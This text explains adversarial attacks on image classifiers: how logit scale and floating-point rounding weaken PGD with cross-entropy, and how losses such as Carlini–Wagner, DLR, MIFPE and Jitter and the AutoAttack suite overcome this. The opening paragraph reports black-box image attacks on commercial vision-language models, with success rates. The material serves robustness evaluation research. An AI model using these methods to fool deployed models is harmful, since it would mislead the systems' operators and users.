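Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that, with the target image fixed, the gradients from two crops were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.1) once the crops overlapped by less than 80%. They attribute this to the fixed patches of vision transformers, since even a small shift changes the content of every patch. The gradients of a ResNet-50 stayed much more consistent. The attack on vision-language models in *MAA* (2025) enlarges the image and passes it through the surrogate one window at a time, for the related reason that surrogates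 that split an image into separate patches tend to miss details at the patch boundaries.

Zhao and colleagues responded by averaging the gradients from ten crops per step and choosing more stable target images.

| Model | Earlier attack (%) | Improved attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 |

Going back to a single crop lowered attack success by 11 points on GPT-6 Astra and 14 on GPT-6 Luna. The tests used 100 image pairs, and at a budget of 4/255 every attack was weak against the two hardest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The benefit of averaging fits Jiang and Chen's account of noisy gradients. They measured a gradient consistency of 0.72 for CLIP, which is in the range of ordinary classifiers and far below the 0.98 of robust ones.

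### How much invariance to size explains

Convolution treats an object the same way wherever it lies in the image, apart from effects at the borders and from layers that skip positions. It does not do this for different sizes, so models have to learn tolerance to resizing mostly from training, as they do with pixel scaling. Perfect invariance to resizing would not help an attacker either, because every resized copy would give the same gradient.

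Much of DIM's effect also comes from changing the image's position. Jiang and Chen tested its random shifts and resizing separately, using a version that enlarges the image by up to 10%. On ordinary surrogates, shifts added 8.5 points on average and resizing added 4.4. On robust surrogates, shifts subtracted 2.3 points and resizing subtracted 9.7. Peng and colleagues found that resizing works better without padding, but they tested targeted attacks with far larger changes of size, so their results don't contradict this.

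A surrogate's tolerance of size changes could still limit how far an attacker can usefully resize images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary surrogates lost 6.9 points on average when images were shrunk to 60% of their side length. But they also lost 3.9 points when the 32 × 32 images were shrunk by a single pixel, and only 0.7 when they were shrunk to 90%. Declining tolerance for larger size changes would not explain why the smaller change caused the larger loss, so interpolation probably matters as well.

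In targeted attacks, the loss depends on the target class, so a resized copy can still provide a useful gradient even if the surrogate no longer recognises the original object. This may be why size changes that would break the loss-preserving assumption work so well in targeted attacks.

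## How logit size weakens an attack, and the losses that avoid it

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a positive constant does not change its predictions, but it changes the steps of an attack that uses the cross-entropy loss. Small logits make the attack push towards all the wrong classes at once, and large ones can make the gradient round to zero. Several later losses remove this dependence on logit size, but each fails in different cases.

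### The gradient for rescaled logits

If a network's logits are αz for some α > 0, the cross-entropy loss on an image with true class y has the same input gradient as with a rescaled final layer:

$$\nabla_x J = \alpha\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\Big)$$

Here p_i is the probability that softmax computes from the rescaled logits. Because these probabilities add up to 1, the sum can pair every wrong class with the true one:

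$$\nabla_x J = \alpha(1-p_y)\sum_{i\neq y} w_i\,\nabla_x(z_i - z_y), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\alpha z_i}}{\sum_{j\neq y} e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

Each term ∇(z_i − z_y) points in the direction that most quickly raises the logit of wrong class i relative to that of the true class. The weights w_i add up to 1 and determine the direction of the whole gradient, while α(1 − p_y) only scales its length. FGSM, PGD and the momentum attacks discard the length, so in exact arithmetic α affects their steps only through the weights.

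As α approaches 0, every weight approaches 1/(K − 1), and the attack pushes all the wrong classes up equally. This wastes effort on classes that are far behind, since the attack succeeds as soon as one wrong class overtakes the true one. As α grows, the weight of the runner-up (the wrong class with the highest logit) approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0. The attack may then miss another class that it could have reached within the budget.

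### Logits of 3, 1 and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic

Suppose the logits are 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The table shows how α changes the weights of the two wrong classes and the factor that sets the gradient's length, all calculated exactly.

| α | Weight of the runner-up | Weight of the third class | α(1 − p_y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.0066 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.156 |
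| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | practically 100% | 4 × 10⁻⁴² % | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ |

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Software typically multiplies the gradient of the true logit by α(p_y − 1) and the gradient of each wrong logit by αp_i. The next table compares the exact multipliers with the computed ones.

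| α | | True class | Runner-up | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exact and computed | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 10 | exact | −2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | computed | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 100 | exact | −1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹²⁹ |
| 100 | computed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes are too small to represent (underflow), so the gradient is exactly zero. Its sign is also zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

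The damage at α = 10 is harder to notice because the gradient is not zero. The true class has a probability of 0.999999998, which rounds to 1, so its multiplier becomes 0. The attack still pushes the runner-up's logit up but no longer pushes the true one down. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradient is (50, −20) for the true logit and (20, 10) for the runner-up's. The correct direction is the second gradient minus the first, (−30, 30), so the attack should lower the first pixel and raise the second. After rounding, only (20, 10) remains and the attack raises both pixels. This raises both logits by 30 times the step size, so the gap between them does not change.

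Both failures depend on the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit. The middle column of the next table is calculated from the spacing of numbers just below 1 in each floating-point format. The last column comes from *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

| Number format | Gap at which the true class's probability rounds to 1 | Gap at which the runner-up's probability becomes 0 |
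|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 17.3 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 37.4 | 744.4 |

An evaluator who runs a model in 16-bit arithmetic to save memory therefore reaches both failures much sooner.

Some published defences have logits this large. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 defence and found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss, the same attack became far more effective. But dividing by a fixed number only partly solves the problem, because the right number differs between models and dividing by too much leads to equal weights.

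Very small logits can also weaken an attack. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks. One had unusually large logits, and two had logits so close to zero that their highest probability for any image was below 0.51. For these three and a fourth with irregular gradients, PGD on cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy more than 7 points higher than stronger attacks did. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that when the logits are small, the loss barely changes from step to step. But PGD ignores the length of the gradient, so a more likely cause is that cross-entropy gives the wrong classes nearly equal weights.

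### The Carlini–Wagner margin

Carlini and Wagner avoided the exponentials by using the difference between two logits as the loss:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

The margin loss is z_r − z_y, where z_y is the logit of the true class and z_r is the largest of the other logits. It is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. Multiplying the logits by α multiplies both the loss and its gradient by α, which leaves the gradient's direction unchanged. PGD therefore takes the same steps on this loss with logits of 300, 100 and 0 as with 3, 1 and 0. These steps go in nearly the same direction as steps on cross-entropy would at a large α if there were no rounding error.

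Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle still cause gradient masking. This would happen only in a narrow range of scales, where the logits are large enough for the model to tell the classes apart but the pixel gradients, which pass through many more multiplications, are too small to represent. An attack whose step size depends on the gradient's length would be more sensitive to rescaling, but the usual ℓ∞ attacks don't use that length.

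The more practical weakness is that the loss includes only one wrong class at a time. If the runner-up's region is out of reach within the budget but another class's is not, the attack can keep pushing towards the runner-up. Cross-entropy at a moderate α gives some weight to both classes.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein's own loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by another difference of logits. If π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the classes with the highest, second-highest and third-highest logits, the loss is

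$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Multiplying the logits by α multiplies the loss's numerator and denominator by α, and adding a constant to every logit changes neither, so the loss stays the same in both cases. For example, the loss is −2/3 for logits of 3, 1 and 0, and also for 300, 100 and 0. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

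The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. When the classifier is right, differentiating the ratio gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{(z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3})\nabla_x z_{\pi_2} - (z_{\pi_2}-z_{\pi_3})\nabla_x z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2})\nabla_x z_{\pi_3}}{(z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3})^2}$$

The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the three logits when they are 3, 1 and 0. The figures are scaled so that the push on the runner-up is always 1.

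| Loss | True class | Runner-up | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, α = 0.01 | −1.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Cross-entropy, α = 1 | −1.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.33 | 1 | −0.67 |

DLR can give twice as much weight to lowering the third class's logit as to lowering the true class's logit. If the runner-up and the third class have equal logits, it gives no weight to lowering the true class. As the runner-up's logit approaches that of the true class, the weight on the third class shrinks and the direction approaches that of the Carlini–Wagner loss. Croce and Hein designed the denominator to favour points where the runner-up is close to the true class and well ahead of the third, and they found DLR the more reliable loss. Across their models, the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better. Logit size is unlikely to explain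 that difference, because it does not affect the steps of either attack.

The formula needs at least three classes. When the true class ranks third, the numerator equals the denominator, so the loss is always exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. This doesn't affect the count of successes against a fixed model, because the image is already misclassified, but it is a problem when the attacker wants to push the image further across the boundary, for example to fool a randomised defence.

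For attacks aimed at a particular class t, Croce and Hein use

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

The targeted version needs at least four classes. With the original denominator, the loss would be constant whenever the true class ranked first and the target third. AutoAttack runs the targeted version once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which also counters the tendency to focus on the runner-up. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version was stronger than the untargeted version with five random restarts on 35 of 36 models.

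DLR still relies on useful gradients of the logits. One defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output change abruptly as the image changes. Attacks using either DLR or cross-entropy overestimated its robustness, and an attack that uses random search instead of gradients did better.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. It has no loss to rescale, because it doesn't try to raise a loss within a fixed budget. Since it finds the size of change needed for each input, one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each.

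At each step, the attack treats the logits as linear around the current image x. The boundary between the true class c and another class l is then a flat surface, and its distance is

$$d_p(x,\pi_l) = \frac{|z_l(x) - z_c(x)|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_l(x) - \nabla_x z_c(x)\rVert_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q} = 1$$

In the two-pixel example, the logits are 2 apart and the difference of their gradients is (−30, 30). For the ℓ∞ distance, q is 1, so the denominator is 30 + 30 = 60 and the distance is 2/60 ≈ 0.033, or about 8.5/255. With logits 100 times larger, the distance is 200/6000, which is the same.

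The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks the class with the nearest boundary and finds the closest points on that boundary to the current image and to the original image, with every pixel kept in its valid range.
2. It moves to a weighted average of the two points, overshooting slightly to cross the boundary. The share of the original image's point pulls the search back towards a small perturbation.
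3. If the new image is misclassified, the attack records it and moves back a tenth of the way to the original image before continuing.
4. After the last step, it searches along the line between the original and the best adversarial example for the point where the prediction changes.

Croce and Hein prove that the attack's output does not change when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant α or shifted by any constant. Scaling has no effect because α cancels in the equation of the flat surface, in the distance and in the final search, and the other steps depend only on geometry. The attack also avoids the exponentials that cause underflow.

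FAB can fail despite this invariance. It didn't lower accuracy at all on the defence whose output jumps. Croce and Hein found it unsuitable for randomised defences, because it returns images right at the boundary, and a small random change can lead the network to classify them correctly again. FAB can also need a lot of computation, since it uses the gradient of every logit to find the nearest boundary. For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein propose a version that fixes one target class, so the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of classes.

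### Angles instead of logits

SI-PGD, the attack by Xu and colleagues, changes what enters softmax. The last layer computes each logit from a feature vector h and a weight vector W_k, plus a bias:

$$z_k = W_k\cdot h + b_k = \lVert W_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k + b_k$$

where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. SI-PGD drops the lengths and the bias and follows the gradient of

$$-\log \frac{e^{s\cos\theta_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

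with the usual PGD steps. Xu and colleagues set s = 15. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant does not alter the angles, so the attack takes the same steps. When they multiplied the logits of a defended model by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, accuracy under PGD varied considerably while accuracy under SI-PGD stayed level.

However, the cosines ignore the biases and the lengths of the weight vectors, so the class with the largest cosine may differ from the class that the model predicts. Suppose the features have length 1, there are no biases, and the true class has a weight vector of length 2 and a cosine of 0.5, while a wrong class has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. The logits are 1.0 and 0.8, so the model is right, but the wrong class has the larger cosine. SI-PGD works well only when the classes have similar weight lengths and biases. DLR doesn't have this problem, because it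 compares the logits themselves.

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that the gradient of their loss can never vanish. They argue that the gradient is zero only if the true class's probability is almost 1, which in the two-class case requires the cosines to differ by something like 10⁵. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so they cannot differ by more than 2.

The proof leaves out the multiplier s, which appears only in the later formula for the attack's steps. With s = 1, the probability of the true class can't exceed 0.88 for two classes or 0.45 for ten. With s = 15, the scaled cosines can differ by up to 30, and the true class's probability rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic once the unscaled cosines differ by more than about 1.16. The wrong classes' probabilities would underflow to zero in 32-bit arithmetic only if s were above 51. In practice the omission does little harm at s = 15. If ten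 classes have evenly spread weight vectors and an image's features point exactly along its own class's vector, the cosines differ by 1.11, which is below the 1.16 threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic, that difference makes the wrong classes' probabilities underflow.

The proof has a second gap. Even when the softmax part is not zero, the cosines may have no gradient, because a cosine is flat at its maximum and minimum. If two classes have weight vectors that point in opposite directions, an image whose features lie exactly along the first vector has cosines of 1 and −1. Neither changes to first order when the features move, so the gradient is zero, contrary to the claim. PGD's random start makes this case unlikely, but the example shows that bounded cosines are not enough for a proof. Internal activations with flat or discontinuous responses can also block the gradient before it reaches the image.

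Against seven defences, a single run of SI-PGD lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points more than PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss did. The gain over ordinary PGD was larger, but part of that comes from avoiding the scale problem. Xu and colleagues also trained defences using the same angles. As they raised s in training from 10 to 60, accuracy under SI-PGD rose from 53.3% to 58.5%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.1% to 49.1%. SI-PGD therefore became a less accurate measure of robustness for networks trained on a loss like its own.

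### Dividing by the gap between the top two logits

MIFPE, a loss from Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits for each image:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{MIFPE}}(z,y) = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T\,z}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2}},\; y\right), \qquad T = 1$$

The attack treats the gap in the denominator as a constant when it computes the gradient. With two classes, the divided logits always differ by exactly 1, so differentiating through the denominator as well would give a gradient of zero.

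Dividing the logits by the gap between the top two turns both 3, 1, 0 and 300, 100, 0 into 1.5, 0.5, 0, which gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Because the top two logits are then always 1 apart, the true class of a correctly classified image never has a probability above about 0.73, far from the values near 1 where rounding matters. In this example, the attack pushes the logits of the true class, runner-up and third class in the ratio −1.61 : 1 : 0.61. All the classes contribute, unlike in the Carlini–Wagner and DLR losses.

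MIFPE divides the logits by the gap between the top two, so it makes them much larger near the decision boundary, where the gap is small. Logits of 1.001, 1 and 0 become 1001, 1000 and 0, and the third class's probability underflows to zero. MIFPE then follows the same direction as the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is fine if the runner-up is the right class to target. When the top two logits are equal, the formula divides by zero, so an implementation needs a safeguard.

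Yu and Xu attribute the failures of cross-entropy to rounding errors as well as underflow. They note in their slides that many models have gaps well below the underflow threshold, so underflow can't explain every case. The example at α = 10 above shows how rounding can mislead an attack before underflow occurs.

Yu and colleagues later replaced T = 1 with a value t* calculated afresh at each step. While an untargeted attack has not yet succeeded, its most important term is the gradient of z_π₂ − z_π₁, which the loss multiplies by

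$$g(t) = c\,(1 - p_{\pi_1}), \qquad c = \frac{t}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}}$$

where the probability comes from the logits cz. They assume a fixed bound on the rounding error, so the relative error is smallest when g is largest. A small t makes c small, and a large t makes 1 − p small, so the best value lies between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t^* = \frac{(z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2})\,B(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}, \quad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{\pi_1})\,e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}$$

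B and S depend on c, which contains t, so the equation for t has to be solved numerically. For two classes, the solution is always about 1.28. For logits of 3, 1 and 0, it is about 1.23, where g is less than 3% larger than at t = 1. The improvement in the tests was also small. Compared with MIFPE, T-MIFPE lowered accuracy by at most 0.19 points on 15 CIFAR-10 defences and did marginally worse on two ImageNet models.

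Once the image is misclassified, their analysis gives a very different factor:

$$t^* = \max\left\{1,\; \frac{\lambda\,(z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2})}{z_{\pi_1}-z_y}\right\}$$

where λ is the underflow threshold, 103.3 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the true class has just fallen to second place, t* jumps from about 1.2 to 103.3. The wrong class in first place then takes almost all the probability, and the attack widens its lead over the true class just as the Carlini–Wagner loss would. Rounding causes no trouble here, because the true class's multiplier is close to −1 before scaling instead of close to 0.

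The theory is probably wrong about why MIFPE improves on cross-entropy. Its absolute error bound, about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, suits the subtraction p_y − 1, but the small probabilities of wrong classes keep their relative precision until they underflow. Most adversarially trained networks are also not confident enough for either rounding in the subtraction or underflow to matter. Schwinn and colleagues measured an average confidence of about 0.67 on such networks, excluding the few with irregular logits. At that level, 1 − p_y is about a third and the computer calculates it almost exactly. MIFPE still beat cross-entropy on those networks by around 2 or 3 points. The more likely cause is that dividing by the logit gap changes the weights of the wrong classes, especially near the decision boundary. The rounding explanation fits the few defences with very large logits, where the gains were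 also by far the largest.

### Normalised outputs with added noise

The loss by Schwinn and colleagues, called Jitter, rescales the logits by their largest absolute value and feeds them to softmax:

$$\hat z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{a\,z}{\lVert z\rVert_\infty}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z + n - Y\rVert_2$$

Here a is a constant that the attacker chooses, Y is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and n is Gaussian noise redrawn at each step. The rescaled logits lie between −a and a, so for a below about 8.6 their differences can't reach the 32-bit rounding threshold. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the rescaled logits, but adding the same number to all of them does. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 have normalised values of 1, 0.33 and 0. Adding 100 to each logit leaves the predictions unchanged, but the normalised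 values become 1, 0.98 and 0.97, which makes the weights of the wrong classes nearly equal again.

The noise addresses a separate problem, which is that untargeted attacks on the 19 networks mostly pushed images into a few similar classes, such as cats into dogs. The noise randomly strengthens or weakens each class's part in the gradient, which leads the attack to try other classes. Schwinn and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a Euclidean distance because, they explain, cross-entropy depends only on the output for the true class, so the noise would not have this effect.

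They added the parts one at a time on one of the networks with very small logits. With cross-entropy, its accuracy under attack was 52.3%. Rescaling the logits lowered this to 18.3%, then changing to the Euclidean distance lowered it to 18.1%, and adding the noise lowered it to 7.5%. Most of the improvement on this network came from fixing the logit scale, which here meant making the logits larger. The full loss was the strongest on all 19 networks, but on 17 of them its lead over the next-best loss was 1.4 points or less.

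After the attack succeeds, Jitter divides the loss by the length of the perturbation and keeps a new perturbation only if it also fools the model. This makes the perturbations smaller by an average factor of 2.85, without losing any successful attacks.

### Starting with cross-entropy and switching to DLR

An attack can change its loss as it runs. Al-Najjar and Jelasity combined two losses inside Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented in April 2026. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. Whenever the loss stops rising often enough, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

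The simplest variant computes the initial gradient with cross-entropy and runs the main loop with DLR. On a CIFAR-10 defence with a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack was 70.3% with cross-entropy throughout, 68.2% with DLR throughout and 67.7% with the switch. The reverse order gave 69.6%. The targeted attack over several classes lowered accuracy to 67.3% but took about seven times as long as any of the other attacks.

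The first gradient probably matters so much because the first step is so large. Moving each pixel by twice the budget and then clipping puts every pixel at one of its two limits, so the sign of that gradient alone determines the corner where the search begins. The image is usually still far from the boundary then, and much of DLR's gradient acts on the logit of the third-ranked class, whereas cross-entropy lowers the true class's logit more directly. DLR's direction improves as the image approaches the boundary.

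A refined version lowered the figure to 67.4%. For its first few steps, it maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss for the class that ranks tenth:

$$\frac{z_y - z_{\pi_{10}}}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

While the image is correctly classified, lowering the true logit z_y raises this ratio, even though z_y has a plus sign in the numerator. This is because z_y also appears in the denominator, and the numerator is the larger of the two differences. Raising the logits of the third and fourth classes also raises the ratio. The early steps therefore bring the logits of more wrong classes closer to the true one before the attack switches to DLR.

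Al-Najjar and Jelasity recommend the switch as a replacement for AutoAttack's DLR component. It saves time mainly when the targeted attack would take too long to run. When they combined each version with the targeted attack, the results on this model were within 0.06 points of one another.

### Calibrated logits in targeted transfer attacks

Logit size also affects targeted transfer attacks, which lower the cross-entropy loss for a chosen class t. *Logit calibration* adjusts the logits before computing this loss, most simply by dividing them by a temperature T, so that α = 1/T. The attack then raises the target logit relative to every other logit z_i, with a weight proportional to e^{z_i/T}.

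*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) found that with cross-entropy the gap between the target's logit and the others soon stops growing, and proposed that this limits transfer. With 1,000 classes and a target logit 15 above each of the others, the other classes have a total probability of 0.0003, so the loss can hardly fall any further. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 5 shrinks the gap to 3 and raises that probability to 0.98.

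A shorter gradient doesn't by itself stop the usual transfer attacks, because they normalise the gradient and step along its sign. But raising the temperature T also changes the gradient's direction. If one competing class has a logit 8 above the other 998, it receives 75% of the gradient's weight on competing classes at T = 1 but only 0.5% at T = 5. At the higher temperature, the attack raises the target class above all the others instead of mainly above its closest competitor. This could plausibly help transfer, because the closest competitor on the surrogate need not be the closest on the model being attacked.

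Calibration helps in the reported experiments, but *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reports that the best adjustment depended on the surrogate. It was T = 5 for ResNet-50 and T = 10 for DenseNet-121, while VGG-16 did better with an adjustment based on the margin between logits. An attacker would therefore have to search for the right setting for each new surrogate. To avoid this, the paper uses a normalisation based on the Gaussian distribution, which gave higher targeted success than the logit loss −z_t, a strong and simple alternative. The logit loss avoids the scale problem because multiplying the logits doesn't change the direction of its gradient, but it ignores whether other classes rise along with the target.

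The transfer experiments on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 favoured shrinking the logits, whereas T-MIFPE can enlarge them. For a targeted attack that has not yet succeeded, Yu and colleagues derive a multiplier as large as underflow allows, which concentrates the attack on the leading class. T-MIFPE minimises numerical error on a single known model and was tested only in untargeted attacks, while calibration is meant to produce a perturbation that also works on other models. A scale that suits a white-box test may therefore be a poor choice for transfer.

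## What attacks independent of logit size found in published defences

Attacks whose strength doesn't depend on logit size have cut the measured robustness of some published defences by 30 percentage points or more, in a few cases to zero. On most adversarially trained networks, they lower it by one to four points. Logit size explains only part of the large drops, because these attacks differ from older ones in other ways, such as aiming at several wrong classes in turn.

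### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks so that one could succeed where another failed. They fixed all the settings in advance, which leaves an evaluator nothing to tune:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps. It checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.
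2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, in which logit size cancels, takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, also takes 100 steps towards each of those nine classes.
4. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, only the model's scores, and may query the model 5,000 times.

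Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after all four attacks, so accuracy can be lower than under any single attack. On one network, Square Attack alone left 20.4% accuracy and AutoAttack left 18.5%.

### The re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them, and more than 30 for 8 of those. The other model's result differed from the reported figure by 0.03 points, and its developers had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

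The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. On its own, it beat the reported figure for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 21 for cross-entropy. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while cross-entropy was once 89 points behind.

Ten of the 49 models were at least 10 percentage points more accurate under the cross-entropy attack than under AutoAttack. The table shows six of these, all for CIFAR-10, with their robust accuracy in per cent, first as the developers reported it and then under each attack.

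| Defence | Reported | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, nine targets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 43.2 | 79.7 | 44.5 | 41.2 | 40.2 |
| A replacement for cross-entropy training | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.4 | 49.4 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.2 | 56.6 | 48.4 | 35.9 | 34.2 |
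| Keeping only the largest activations | 52.4 | 40.0 | 31.3 | 32.3 | 18.5 |

For the first two defences, replacing cross-entropy with untargeted DLR closed about 90% or more of the gap to AutoAttack. For the next three it closed between 37% and 63%, and targeting nine classes in turn closed most of the rest. The shares for untargeted DLR are upper limits on the effect of logit size, because DLR also changes how much weight the attack gives each class, and the untargeted DLR attack had five restarts.

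The last defence makes gradients unreliable, and Square Attack found most of its weaknesses. A longer run, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, so AutoAttack's figure of 18.5% was also too high.

In nine tests of defences with a random component, cross-entropy left accuracy 0.6 to 5.4 points lower than DLR did. Croce and Hein explain that cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class, which matters because a randomised defence may misclassify an input on one run and classify it correctly on the next. Under AutoAttack, these defences' accuracy was 5.9 to 37.7 points below the reported figures.

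### Neural level sets

The neural-level-sets defence directly controls the position of the decision boundary during training. Croce and Hein found that the gradients of its CIFAR-10 network were almost entirely zero until they divided the logits by a constant.

Yu and colleagues later attacked it with 100 steps of PGD and changed only the loss. The network classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly.

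| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 79.12 |
| GAMA-PGD, which uses softmax probabilities | 79.69 |
| PGD with DLR | 45.10 |
| PGD with MIFPE | 40.15 |
| PGD with T-MIFPE | 40.12 |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner margin | 40.07 |
| AutoAttack | 39.77 |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin between two logits lowered accuracy by 39 points, to within 0.3 points of the accuracy under AutoAttack. DLR was 5 points weaker than the margin loss, although neither depends on logit size.

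The error would have put the network first instead of second from last among the 15 CIFAR-10 defences that Yu and colleagues tested with a limit on each pixel's change. It was 11 points ahead of the next defence under cross-entropy, but only 0.01 points ahead of the last under AutoAttack.

The defence's reported accuracy was 43.17%, not 79%, and Croce and Hein's original AutoAttack run lowered it to 40.22%. A careless test could therefore have badly overstated the defence's robustness, but the published figure was not hugely inflated. On handwritten digits, the same training method had a reported accuracy of 97.35%, compared with 99.10% under the cross-entropy attack and 90.85% under AutoAttack.

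### GAIRAT and logits that are too small

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) weights each training image by how many PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify it. Images that need fewer steps lie closer to the decision boundary and receive larger weights. The weights average 1, and the method weights all images equally for an initial period of training.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the logits by a constant α before computing the cross-entropy loss. The constant affects only the search for adversarial examples. They tried values from 0.01 to 100 on GAIRAT, on ordinary adversarial training and on "friendly" adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples. GAIRAT did worst at α = 10 and the other two at α = 1.

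| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 20 steps, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 |

Their abstract rounds the figures for GAIRAT's fall to 55% and 44%. When each network is attacked at its worst value of α, GAIRAT is about 3 points less robust than ordinary adversarial training, instead of 7 points more robust. PGD with 200 very small steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so the usual check of adding more steps would have missed the problem.

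Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits by ten restores vanishing gradients, and cite the rescaling experiment by Croce and Hein. But Croce and Hein did the opposite, dividing the logits of a network whose logits were too large. If a defence becomes weaker when its logits are multiplied by ten, they were probably too small. Small logits make the attack push almost equally towards all nine wrong classes, and the multiplication corrects this. GAIRAT's low weights on easy images could plausibly produce small logits, since they do little to increase the network's confidence during training, but Hitaj and colleagues did not measure this.

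Multiplying the logits by α is a useful diagnostic, because any difference in measured accuracy between values of α must come from the attack. It is less convenient as a general attack, because the evaluator must search for α. With α = 10, for example, friendly adversarial training would appear 22 points more robust than at α = 1. Running AutoAttack on GAIRAT would have avoided the search, but Hitaj and colleagues did not do so.

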